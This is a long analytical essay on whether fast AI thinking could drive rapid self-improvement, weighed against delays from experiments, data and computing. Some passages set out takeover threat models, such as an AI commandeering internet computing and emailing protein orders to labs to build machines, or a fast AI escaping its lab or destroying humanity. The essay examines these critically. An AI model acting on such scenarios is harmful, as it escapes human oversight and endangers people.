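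Many of the results were cheap. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or major progress on, ten long-standing problems, including how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. An internal version of GPT-6 Astra produced all ten results. The tokens it used would cost about $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol's price, or about $200 a problem.

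On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that an average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they estimate very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about one in eleven. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000 once failures are included, which is still less than a few months of a mathematician's salary. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October it had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, so a checker is useful even to a very capable model.

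Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so they are usually much less concentrated than at their peak. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension, which also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. According to Yang's 2026 report for the Chinese site DoNews, OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. The key step was constructing a new auxiliary equation.

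The same announcement included a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of values for *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Cleverer methods take fewer, but under the hypothesis the number must still grow exponentially, as 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Hundreds of papers had relied on it to argue that other problems are hard. Anthropic refuted it separately, and reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Here thinking produced a new fact and removed a false belief that specialists had held for decades.

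Cryptography is similar, because a weakness in a published scheme follows from its design, even if nobody has noticed it yet. For two years, experts had reviewed HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Designers measure key strength in bits, so halving it from 128 to 64 would cut an attacker's work from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>64</sup>. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

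Software flaws likewise follow from the code. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that AI accounts for most of the extra flaws disclosed in 2026 in cURL and OpenSSL, two programs that much of the internet uses. The increase is generally smaller for more serious flaws, and databases of flaws that attackers exploit have grown much more slowly than databases of known flaws. More thinking has produced more knowledge here, but the average flaw found seems to matter less.

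### Faster search or better ideas?

These results would support the argument from speed most directly if they came from doing the old kind of thinking faster. The search for elliptic curves of high rank is the closest example. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions in which *x* and *y* are both fractions. Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record rose by one in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell announced curves of rank 30 and 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude took days to beat a record on which mathematicians had spent years.

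By November the record rank was 32. The searchers had examined an estimated 10<sup>19</sup> curves and found three with a rank of at least 32, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI. All the new record curves came from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, though Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has since found more places to apply it. Nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three curves, thinks settling this would take "some kind of genuine new idea", and Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

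By contrast, the model didn't produce the October proofs by thinking for longer than people had. An English speaker would need about 83 hours to read out 1 million tokens of reasoning, and about 1,700 hours, or 42 working weeks, to read out 20 million. Tokens are a poor measure of thought, but mathematicians had certainly spent more than 42 weeks on many of these problems. The model wasn't mainly searching for lucky counterexamples either, since these make up only 21% of the 372 results, according to Leech and colleagues. djbinder found much the same proportion among AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter for human results over the past decade.

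OpenAI says that its earlier disproof, in May, of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points came from a general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built a system around it to search through proof strategies. Five years earlier, AI systems struggled with primary-school word problems, and it's hard to believe they would have proved the local smoothing conjecture however long they had run.

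The two cases differ in the formula for repeated attempts, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and *k* is the number of attempts. For curves of rank 32, *p* was about three in 10<sup>19</sup>, and the searchers succeeded by making *k* enormous. For the October problems, better models had raised *p* from almost zero to a level at which a few hours were often enough. Running many copies then multiplied the number of results. A single copy would take 500 days to spend three hours on each of 4,000 problems, so OpenAI could not have produced the results all at once with serial speed alone.

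A better idea can also be worth more than any realistic gain in speed. A computer a million times faster could try every combination for only 20 more variables in 3-SAT, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. Even 8051 has a shortcut. It is 49 less than 8,100, so

8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97,

and anyone who notices this can skip all 23 divisions.

The source of the better ideas is less clear. Some seem to come from knowing all of mathematics at once. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another, which Sauer had used in a paper that a colleague later extended. The trick and both papers turned up in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A person could have made the same connections, but only by knowing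 both problems and Sauer's work. This advantage comes more from what the model has read and how well it uses it than from speed.

For self-improvement, the discoveries must also be useful for building AI. Language models spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, includes a method for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables in a number of steps that grows roughly as *n*<sup>9/4</sup>. Doubling the size of the tables means less than five times the work with this method, compared with eight times with the school method. But earlier theoretical records of this kind have had no practical use, because the methods become faster than ordinary ones only on tables far too large for any computer. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also needs a lot more work before it speeds up any real program.

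OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. This lack of understanding is a serious problem for mathematicians, who want to know why a theorem is true. But an AI building its successor could use a method that no person understood, as long as it worked.

### Getting more out of the same data

Kepler's work on Tycho's tables took years, and a fast machine could greatly shorten that sort of work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes a project in which thousands of AI agents took 32 minutes to analyse existing measurements of millions of mouse brain cells. The agents compared the effects of disrupting various genes with the scientific literature and identified possible biological mechanisms. These are hypotheses drawn from old data, and scientists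 still have to test them in the laboratory to find out which are true.

It is easiest to measure how much can be learned without new observations in language models, because researchers can hold the training text fixed and increase the computing. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* because computing for training grows about fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by only 3%. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards, with no limit on computing. They then measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text (lower is better).

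The obvious ways to use more computing soon failed. When the models went over the same text too many times, they began to overfit, or learn the quirks of that particular text, and their predictions of new text got worse. Larger models had the same trouble: one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The remedy was to strengthen weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero and discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Larger models then did better again, and the loss followed the formula

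loss = 3.43 + 0.05/*N*<sup>1.02</sup>,

where *N* is the number of weights in billions. At 1.4 billion weights this gives about 3.47. A model a hundred times larger would reach about 3.43, and no model trained this way could go below that, whatever its size.

Kim and colleagues beat the limit for a single model of any size by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Three models of 300 million weights each were enough. One explanation is that a single model tends to learn one of several useful features in the data, and separately trained models learn different ones. Copies of one finished model would not help in this way because they have all learned the same things. The researchers estimated that using more and larger models could match the standard method trained on 5.17 times as much text, even if both had unlimited computing.

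So the same data contained several times more than the standard method could extract. Most of the gain came from better ways of learning, but each of these reached its own limit as computing increased. A fast machine would have learned almost nothing extra by only repeating the standard training. It might have found the other four-fifths by inventing better methods, although it would have needed many training runs to discover which ones worked. The gain was larger still in a test of further training on mathematical text, where the averaged models did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion.

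Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, after which the benefit of more computing falls quickly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), which reviews that finding, compares ways to train a model before training it on ordinary text. A common one is to start with artificial data, which a program can produce in any quantity. This might work because, as Finzi and colleagues argue, a simple program can produce data with a lot of structure for a limited learner to find. Something in the process must also keep the data sound, as the rules of the game do for AlphaZero, because models trained only on their own output can get worse.

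### The fast reader

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that existing human writing could produce a sudden jump in what an AI knows. Suppose an AI can read roughly as well as a person, but very fast and without forgetting anything. If someone connected it to the internet, it would soon know more than any human scholar. It would get this boost just after reaching human level, without any improvement to its design.

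A near-human AI would already have read most of the internet, because that is how it would have learned to read. More generally, anyone building an AI has an incentive to use every easily available resource as soon as it helps at all, so few such resources are likely to remain unused when the system reaches human level.

Language models have borne out the reply. Developers trained them on a large part of the web when the models could hardly hold a conversation, and they had encyclopaedic knowledge long before they could do research. Bostrom was right that a machine could read more than any scholar, but the benefit arrived gradually and years too early to cause a jump at human level. The gain from reading the existing web also can't be repeated. If the web's text grows by 3% a year, an AI that has read all of it must wait a year for the next 3%, however fast it reads.

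A weaker version of Bostrom's idea could be true. A student who reads a physics textbook at twelve and again at twenty gets more from it the second time, and a better model might get more from text that its predecessors had already read. Kim and colleagues' fivefold gain shows that a model can miss a lot on a first reading. If the ability to use some kinds of text appears suddenly, as when a reader finally understands the notation in mathematical papers, progress could be sudden too. But that jump would come from the improvement in understanding, and we would still need to explain why that improvement was sudden.

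### How much can a few observations tell?

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* makes the boldest case for relying on thought rather than new observations. It is set in a world much like ours, but with an average IQ of 140. One night some stars start to change in brightness in a way that is plainly a signal. People work out that the signal encodes pictures from a universe outside their own. They have a very long time to study each picture before the next arrives, and they use it to deduce how the other universe works. They discover that they live in a computer simulation run by beings who think far more slowly than they do and don't realise how much they have revealed.

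Yudkowsky argues that people greatly underestimate how much a mind could learn from a little data, because they imagine it learning at the pace of human science. He says an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as one possible hypothesis by the third frame. He points out that the laws of physics are not very complicated in absolute terms, and that mathematicians had developed the geometry Einstein used before he needed it.

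Thinking of a theory is much less than knowing that it is true. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two theories change with each observation according to

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation under theory A) / (probability under theory B).

If both theories predict the same picture, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. For an apple near the earth, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are about one part in a billion. The apple falls about 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so the two theories differ by less than the width of an atom, which no webcam can detect. The reasoner could prefer one theory because it is simpler or fits better with the rest of physics, but studying the same three frames for a million subjective years would give it no further evidence.

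Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner also has unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues find that the classical measures of information implicitly assume the same kind of observer. Near-human AI would be nothing like it. The people in Yudkowsky's story are a fairer comparison, since they are only very clever and have plenty of time, but he decided that the pictures would contain enough clues.

Some facts are out of reach even for a reasoner with a perfect theory. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews arguments that the world's unpredictability limits what any intelligence can do. Forecasters measure the weather at a limited number of places, and small measurement errors grow as they project further ahead. If the errors doubled every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead with the same accuracy would require initial errors 2<sup>5</sup>,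 or 32, times smaller. Another ten days would require them to be 32 times smaller again. Forecasters need better instruments, and more of them, to get this precision; a faster computer can't supply it. Similar limits probably apply to predicting what societies will do.

Sotala accepts these limits but doubts that we can learn much from them about how far AI can go, since nothing implies that humans are close to them. Sotala cites an example from the psychologist Gary Klein of how much a person can miss in the evidence they already have. A fire lieutenant's crew were spraying water on a kitchen fire in a one-storey house, with little effect. The room was hotter than it should have been, and strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement that he didn't know existed. Sotala suggests that the lieutenant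 might have worked this out from the same clues with more time, which a mind that thought a thousand times faster would have had.

But the lieutenant could read the clues only because he had been to many other fires. Sotala emphasises that experience builds this kind of expertise only when it comes with feedback. The paper cites research by James Shanteau that lists chess masters, physicists and weather forecasters among the experts who perform well, and stock brokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists among those who perform badly. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. Someone who practises without such feedback may repeat the same mistakes, and a fast mind would only repeat them sooner. Mathematicians are also on the list of good performers, which fits with AI's success in mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

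### The 1911 test

According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The system would get no new observations, so it would have to find the theory by thinking.

One test of what can be learned by thinking is whether a machine given only the knowledge available in 1911 could discover general relativity. Much of what it would need was already in print. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and the mathematics of curved spaces was decades old. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and by 1911 they put the difference at about 43 seconds of arc per century. The machine could check a new theory against that figure. Einstein's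 final equations produced it in November 1915, but the rival theory Gunnar Nordström developed in the years after 1911 did not. The test would therefore show whether a machine can find deep patterns and consequences in existing knowledge, which is much harder than proving a theorem someone else has already stated.

The test would be difficult to run fairly. The developers would have to exclude every later text, including modern introductions to old books, and the remaining text would be far less than today's models train on. A pass would also be hard to judge if the system produced a hundred theories and the examiners, who know the answer, picked out the right one, because Einstein had to decide for himself which theory to believe.

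Even a machine that clearly passed the test could not confirm the theory by thinking alone. In 1911 Einstein predicted how much the sun's gravity would bend starlight, and when he finished his theory in 1915, he doubled the figure. He reached the new figure by thinking, but to check it, astronomers had to photograph stars close to the sun during a total eclipse, and they did not succeed until May 1919.

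## How far would experiments and the outside world slow a fast mind down?

Kevin Kelly's case against runaway progress is that much of science involves waits that faster thinking can't shorten. An astronomer who thought a million times faster would have waited just as long for the eclipse of 1919.

### Kelly's argument

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, Kelly imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears one day in 2045. He predicts that "not much" would happen the next day. He was replying to a scenario in which an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few more hours, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones.

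Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody knows how cells age, and an AI could not find out by reading every published paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to do new experiments, and these can go no faster than the cells' metabolism. Physicists who were a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepts that computers will simulate cells and atoms at high speed, but scientists would have to test each simulation against real cells and atoms, which can't be sped up.

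Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery, perhaps a great deal, and to ask questions that no human would. He only denies that discoveries would pour out in the first minute, day or year. His argument is strong against the two-day scenario, but it doesn't settle whether curing a disease would then take two years or fifty. A century of medical progress in a decade would fit his argument, and most people would still call it an explosion.

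The computer scientist Michael Littman went further. He saw essentially no chance that an AI of roughly human ability would modify itself until it was vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years. He was answering Alexander Kruel, who put questions about AI to a series of experts between 2011 and 2013. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists their answers. Littman doubted that even superhuman introspection can boost intelligence, since intelligence involves trying things in the world and seeing what works. He thought a model of the world is excellent for proposing solutions, but only the world can show whether they are any good.

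This is a good reason to doubt the figure of hours, but a weaker reason to rule out five years, which is enough time for a great many experiments, especially on computers. Littman's distinction between proposing and evaluating also matters less when a machine can do the evaluating, for example by measuring how fast a new program runs.

Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, also starts from experiments. Dietterich, an AI researcher, names four things that a system would have to do over and over:

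1. conduct experiments on the world, without which it could not get beyond existing human knowledge;
2. discover simplifying structures that make hard calculations manageable;
3. design new computing devices and algorithms that use those structures;
4. give the new devices the autonomy and resources to repeat the process.

Dietterich agrees with Kelly that pure reasoning is enough only in special cases, such as mathematics and parts of physics. But he considers the first step clearly feasible, because automated scientists already existed in 2015, and thinks an explosion might be prevented at the fourth step. So the need for experiments could stop an AI, but an AI might also be able to meet that need. Dietterich also thought an explosion would require either a steady supply of new shortcuts or a mistake in what computer scientists believed about hard problems. The refutation of the Exponential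 Time Hypothesis exposed one such mistake.

### The arithmetic of a mixed task

The calculation for Cerebras's office tasks applies to any project. If thinking takes up a share *f* of the time, experiments and other waiting take up the rest, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole runs

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate it with a shopping trip in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the two hours to 12 minutes, so the trip takes 72 minutes instead of 180. That is 2.5 times faster, and even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop.

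| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Limit at any speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

If thinking became a thousand times faster, a project that is 99% thinking would speed up about nine times as much as one that is 90% thinking. Predicting a fast mind's effect on a field of science would therefore require knowing quite precisely how much of the work is waiting. A survey of how scientists spend their week wouldn't show this, because scientists think about one experiment while another is running.

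In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern applies the law to a room, taken from a Japanese cartoon, where a year passes for every day outside. A software company could send its programmers in and have a year's worth of new features the next morning, but it would still have to test them in realistic conditions and deliver them to customers. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for such a room, because its occupants can't send an email or order a part until the year is up, and they still age a year.

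A fast AI has neither problem. It can ask for what it needs. A web page that loads in one second would take more than six minutes of the AI's own time, but it can work on something else until the page arrives. Gwern suspects that people who see little value in speed are picturing a mind locked in the room.

### Thinking more in order to wait less

Once thinking is very fast, speeding it up further gains little. If a project originally spent 90% of its time on thinking and the rest on waiting, and thinking becomes a thousand times faster, thinking takes up less than 1% of the remaining time. Doubling the thinking speed again would shorten the project by less than half a percent. Halving the waiting would raise the overall speedup from 9.9 times to almost 20.

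The limit of 10 assumes that the fast mind runs the same experiments a slow one would have run. Take a ten-year project with nine years of thinking and one year of waiting. At a thousand times the speed, the thinking takes a little over three days, and the project takes just over a year. Now suppose that thinking ten times as much would let the AI find a plan that needs half the waiting. The thinking would take 33 days and the waiting six months, so the project would finish in about seven months, 17 times faster than the original. Nobody knows how much waiting extra thinking can save, and the amount must vary from one problem to another. But if it can save any, a fixed limit taken from Amdahl's law understates what a fast mind can do.

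Michael Anissimov makes a similar argument in his reply to Kelly, which a blog reposted as *Think Twice* (2013). He lists four ways to speed up experimentation: make each experiment faster, make it more efficient, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. Perhaps a better mind could learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

Pooled testing is a simple case in which extra thought saves time. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and a test takes a day. Testing the compounds one at a time may take nearly three years. Testing half of them as a mixture, then half of whichever group must contain the right compound, and so on, takes ten days. Ten tests run at the same time can find it in one day. The experimenter numbers the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and makes ten mixtures. The first contains every compound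 whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. Writing 1 for each mixture that kills the bacterium and 0 for each that doesn't, in order, gives the compound's number in binary.

The trick rarely works this neatly, because real compounds interfere with each other and tests go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a similar exchange, combining many complicated tests and leaving the AI to untangle the data. They also note that people already think more before running a test when tests are expensive. Programmers try things constantly because running a program costs almost nothing. Engineers who build space probes can't do that, so they think much longer before each launch and include instruments that they can later use for experiments nobody has thought of yet.

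Anissimov's examples of faster experiments vary in quality. Chemists have a machine that performs 1,536 tests at once, each with 23 billionths of a litre of a compound, and with cheap enough robots a warehouse could hold a great many of them. He also suggests replacing a weight dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber. An object takes √(2*d*/*g*) seconds to fall a distance *d*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so a fall of 55 metres takes about 3.3 seconds and a fall of one millimetre takes about 0.014 seconds. This makes the experiment 230 times faster, and thousands of chambers would fit on a table. Experiments on patients can't be scaled down this way. For cells, Anissimov proposes networks of chemicals that imitate what a cell does at higher speed, but someone would have to check those networks against real cells.

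He has a better answer to Kelly's point about checking simulations. Scientists have to check a model against the world in real time, but they don't have to do it again for every use. Engineers design a large bridge by calculating from known laws, without building trial bridges first. Once a fast mind had confirmed a model by experiment, it could likewise calculate from it at full speed. This works less well for molecules, where the simulation is often the slow part. A small protein can fold in a thousandth of a second, but simulating that atom by atom can take a supercomputer days or months.

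Another way to save time is to prepare for every possible result instead of waiting for the actual one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers programmed the GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't, so the system would work either way. This takes little extra work for a single uncertain question, but a plan that depends on ten yes-or-no questions has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations of answers to prepare for.

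Their main historical example is the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using improved methods. If "most" means at least half, they worked at least 5.5 times as fast in those two years as in the previous eleven. The speedup came from redesigning a slow step, but people took years to develop the improvements, so the whole project still took thirteen years. A faster mind would have shortened the design work, but it would still have had to build the new machines and test them.

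### What happened with proteins

The protein scenario that Kelly mocked has become a fair test of the dispute. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, and their order largely determines the shape it folds into, so a computer could in principle calculate the shape from the laws of physics. Researchers tried to predict protein shapes for decades with limited success. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international competition about as accurately as laboratories could measure them.

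AlphaFold learned to do this from examples. Biologists had been depositing protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and by 2020 it held about 170,000. To determine a structure, a laboratory typically had to grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays through it, which could take months or years. DeepMind's final training took only weeks. A fast mind in 1971 could not have used the same method because it would have had only a handful of structures to learn from. Kelly was right that the solution would depend on a great deal of slow laboratory work.

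But the laboratories had already done that work when DeepMind started. DeepMind still needed a better method of learning from it, and that came from thinking and from experiments on computers. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, takes AlphaFold as a proof of principle for AI in biology because it did so much better than decades of careful physical modelling. He thinks hundreds of discoveries may be possible using existing knowledge. His example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

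So the first few hours of the scenario look less absurd than they did in 2008, provided the archive already exists. The rest has not come true. The scenario requires an AI to design new proteins that assemble into a working machine, which is much harder than predicting the shapes of natural ones. Somebody also has to make the proteins and test whether they work as expected.

### A laboratory run by an AI

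The closest real counterpart to emailing orders to a laboratory is a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a laboratory in Boston where robots run experiments sent as computer files. They aimed to make a standard test protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up bacteria. This method avoids one of Kelly's delays, because nobody has to wait for living cells to grow.

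GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The six rounds took six months, covered about 29,500 different mixtures, and lowered the cost per gram from the previous record of $698 to $422.

Each mixture had to sit for about 20 hours while the protein formed, which adds up to five days over six rounds. If all the mixtures in a round could have sat side by side, this waiting took up less than 3% of the six months, and a laboratory with no other delays would have finished 36 times faster. Some of the remaining time went on practical problems. In the first round, identical mixtures gave results that varied by more than 40%, and staff had to change some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately. Staff later improved the preparation of the bacterial extract and bought chemicals that GPT-5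 had proposed. GPT-5 also proposed various enzymes, most of which no supplier sold.

Most of the delay in this project came from people, suppliers and equipment, rather than from the pace of cells, which is the subject of Kelly's argument. Such delays are easier to reduce than the time cells take. Better robots or a better-stocked laboratory would have shortened them, but a faster GPT-5 would have made little difference.

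The project also gives some support to the idea that thinking can replace tests. GPT-5 suggested several of the ingredients that made the previous record possible before anyone showed it the paper describing that record. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that once the model had the paper, a web browser and a computer for analysing data, it took three more rounds and two months to beat the record. Smith and colleagues improved the bacterial extract and the DNA at the same point, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better information.

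The robots ran many quick tests at once in plates of 384 tiny wells, but the mixtures get less oxygen there than in a test tube. Of the six best recipes that Smith and colleagues list, the one cheapest in test tubes produced the least protein in the wells. An AI that looked only at yield in the wells would have ranked it last. Fast substitutes for a slow experiment are useful, but someone has to run the slow one now and then to check whether they are reliable.

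Other automated laboratories have similar limits. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots that work around the clock in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, with students on call to repair the machines.

### Drug trials

Waiting is hardest to avoid when the experiment is on people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the American regulator's figures for the three phases of a drug trial. The first takes several months, the second up to two years and the third one to four years, so a drug that passes them all spends roughly two to six and a half years in trials. About 70% of drugs get through the first phase, 33% through the second and 25% to 30% through the third. Multiplying these gives

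0.70 × 0.33 × (0.25 to 0.30) ≈ 0.06 to 0.07,

or about one drug in fifteen.

An AI that predicted perfectly which drugs would succeed could save the cost of testing the fourteen that fail for each one that succeeds. It would not save much time on the successful drug, because doctors would still have to give it to patients and watch what happened. If companies test many drugs side by side, better predictions mean more new medicines a year, but each one still takes years to arrive.

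By October 2026 no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full approval in the United States. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, though it is disputed whether it counts as such a drug. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to develop another candidate, rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* (Pacheco, 2026) reported that rentosertib entered Phase III in September. Insilico had announced the molecule in early 2021, after about eighteen months' work. If it had found the molecule in an afternoon, reaching Phase III would still have taken more than five years, instead of about seven.

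The COVID-19 vaccines are an even more lopsided case. Moderna settled its vaccine's design about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. By Amodei's count, vaccines of this type took nine months to approve, much faster than usual. Two days is less than 1% of nine months, so designing the vaccine instantly would have shortened the wait by less than 1%.

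Nine months was possible because the vaccines worked very well. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect an effect. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter of the patients. Better drugs would therefore have shorter trials. But researchers still couldn't learn in one year what a treatment does after twenty, even with more patients or stronger effects, which is why Amodei thinks research on ageing needs reliable early signs of how fast a person is ageing.

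Amodei forecasts that AI could give us the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, which is about ten times faster. He assumes millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in ten years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both are a hundredfold speedup, but experiments often have to be done in sequence, each building on the last, and a single year leaves little time for that. Ten three-month studies done in sequence take two and a half years, however many laboratories there are and however quickly the AI plans the next study, so a decade is long enough to complete several such sequences but a year is too short.

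These are guesses by Amodei, whose company sells AI, and he based the tenfold figure on judgement rather than on a measurement of how much research time is spent waiting. But the two sides have moved closer together, since Amodei accepts nearly everything Kelly said about cells and colliders, though he still expects most of a century's medical progress within a decade.

### Computers are part of the outside world

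An AI working only on improving AI can avoid waiting for patients, cells and deliveries, but it still has to wait for computers, because it must run its programs to find out whether they work. The faster it thinks, the slower those programs seem to run. At a thousand times human speed, a program that takes ten minutes to compile would seem to take about a week. At a million times human speed, a processor running at a billion cycles per second would seem to run at only a thousand cycles per second.

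How much a fast AI is slowed by its tools depends on where its speed comes from. If new chips run both the AI and its test programs a thousand times faster, the programs keep pace with the AI. If the speed comes from hardware that can only run the AI, as with the small model that Taalas built directly into a chip, the programs run no faster than before.

An AI researcher can at least work on this bottleneck directly, by writing test programs that run faster or finding a small experiment that predicts the result of a large one. Anissimov recommends the same methods for chemistry, but they are easier to use on software because nobody has to build or deliver anything. The number of such experiments a laboratory can run also depends on how many chips it has. For any given experiment and set of chips, though, the computing time is fixed. A week-long training run lasts 19 subjective years for an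 AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person.

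## Would a sped-up mind be bored or frustrated?

A researcher who had to wait 19 years for one training run would probably lose interest long before it finished. Kuipers thought boredom would do far worse damage to a very fast AI, and this reassured him. In his April 2006 note, he admitted that the prospect of human-level AI at electronic speed frightened him on some days. But he doubted that such an AI would stay sane if left alone for a long weekend, which he put at 8,200 subjective years.

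At the high end of his range of speeds, a factor of a hundred million, the weekend would last about 820,000 years for the AI. Boredom is also the only obstacle he mentions. If the AI kept itself busy and created companions, he could imagine no limit to what it might do. It might destroy humanity, on purpose or by accident, or it might leave before the staff came back. His reassurance therefore depends on a guess about how the AI would cope with being alone.

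### Is there enough to do?

The laboratory could have given the AI books to read. A couple of ordinary disks from 2006 could hold about a million books as plain text. At ten subjective hours a book, the AI would spend 1,100 subjective years reading them all, while ten hours passed on the clock. It could also do mathematics or invent games, which require nothing from outside.

The physical world would offer much less. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about a mind that runs 10,000 times faster than a person's. If a friend drops a teacup, this mind watches it sink towards the carpet for several hours. A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, so the correct figure is about 75 minutes. If the friend pauses for two seconds before answering a question, the mind waits five and a half hours, or 23 days if it runs a million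 times faster than a person's.

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) depicts this kind of frustration. An AI tells the man who loves her that talking to him is like reading a book whose words have drifted very far apart, and she and the other AIs then leave. But a slow reply is only this frustrating for someone who does nothing else while waiting. People have played chess by post for centuries, with weeks between moves, and the wait was bearable because they did other things in the meantime. Bostrom expects a fast mind to do much the same, working mostly with digital objects and other fast minds.

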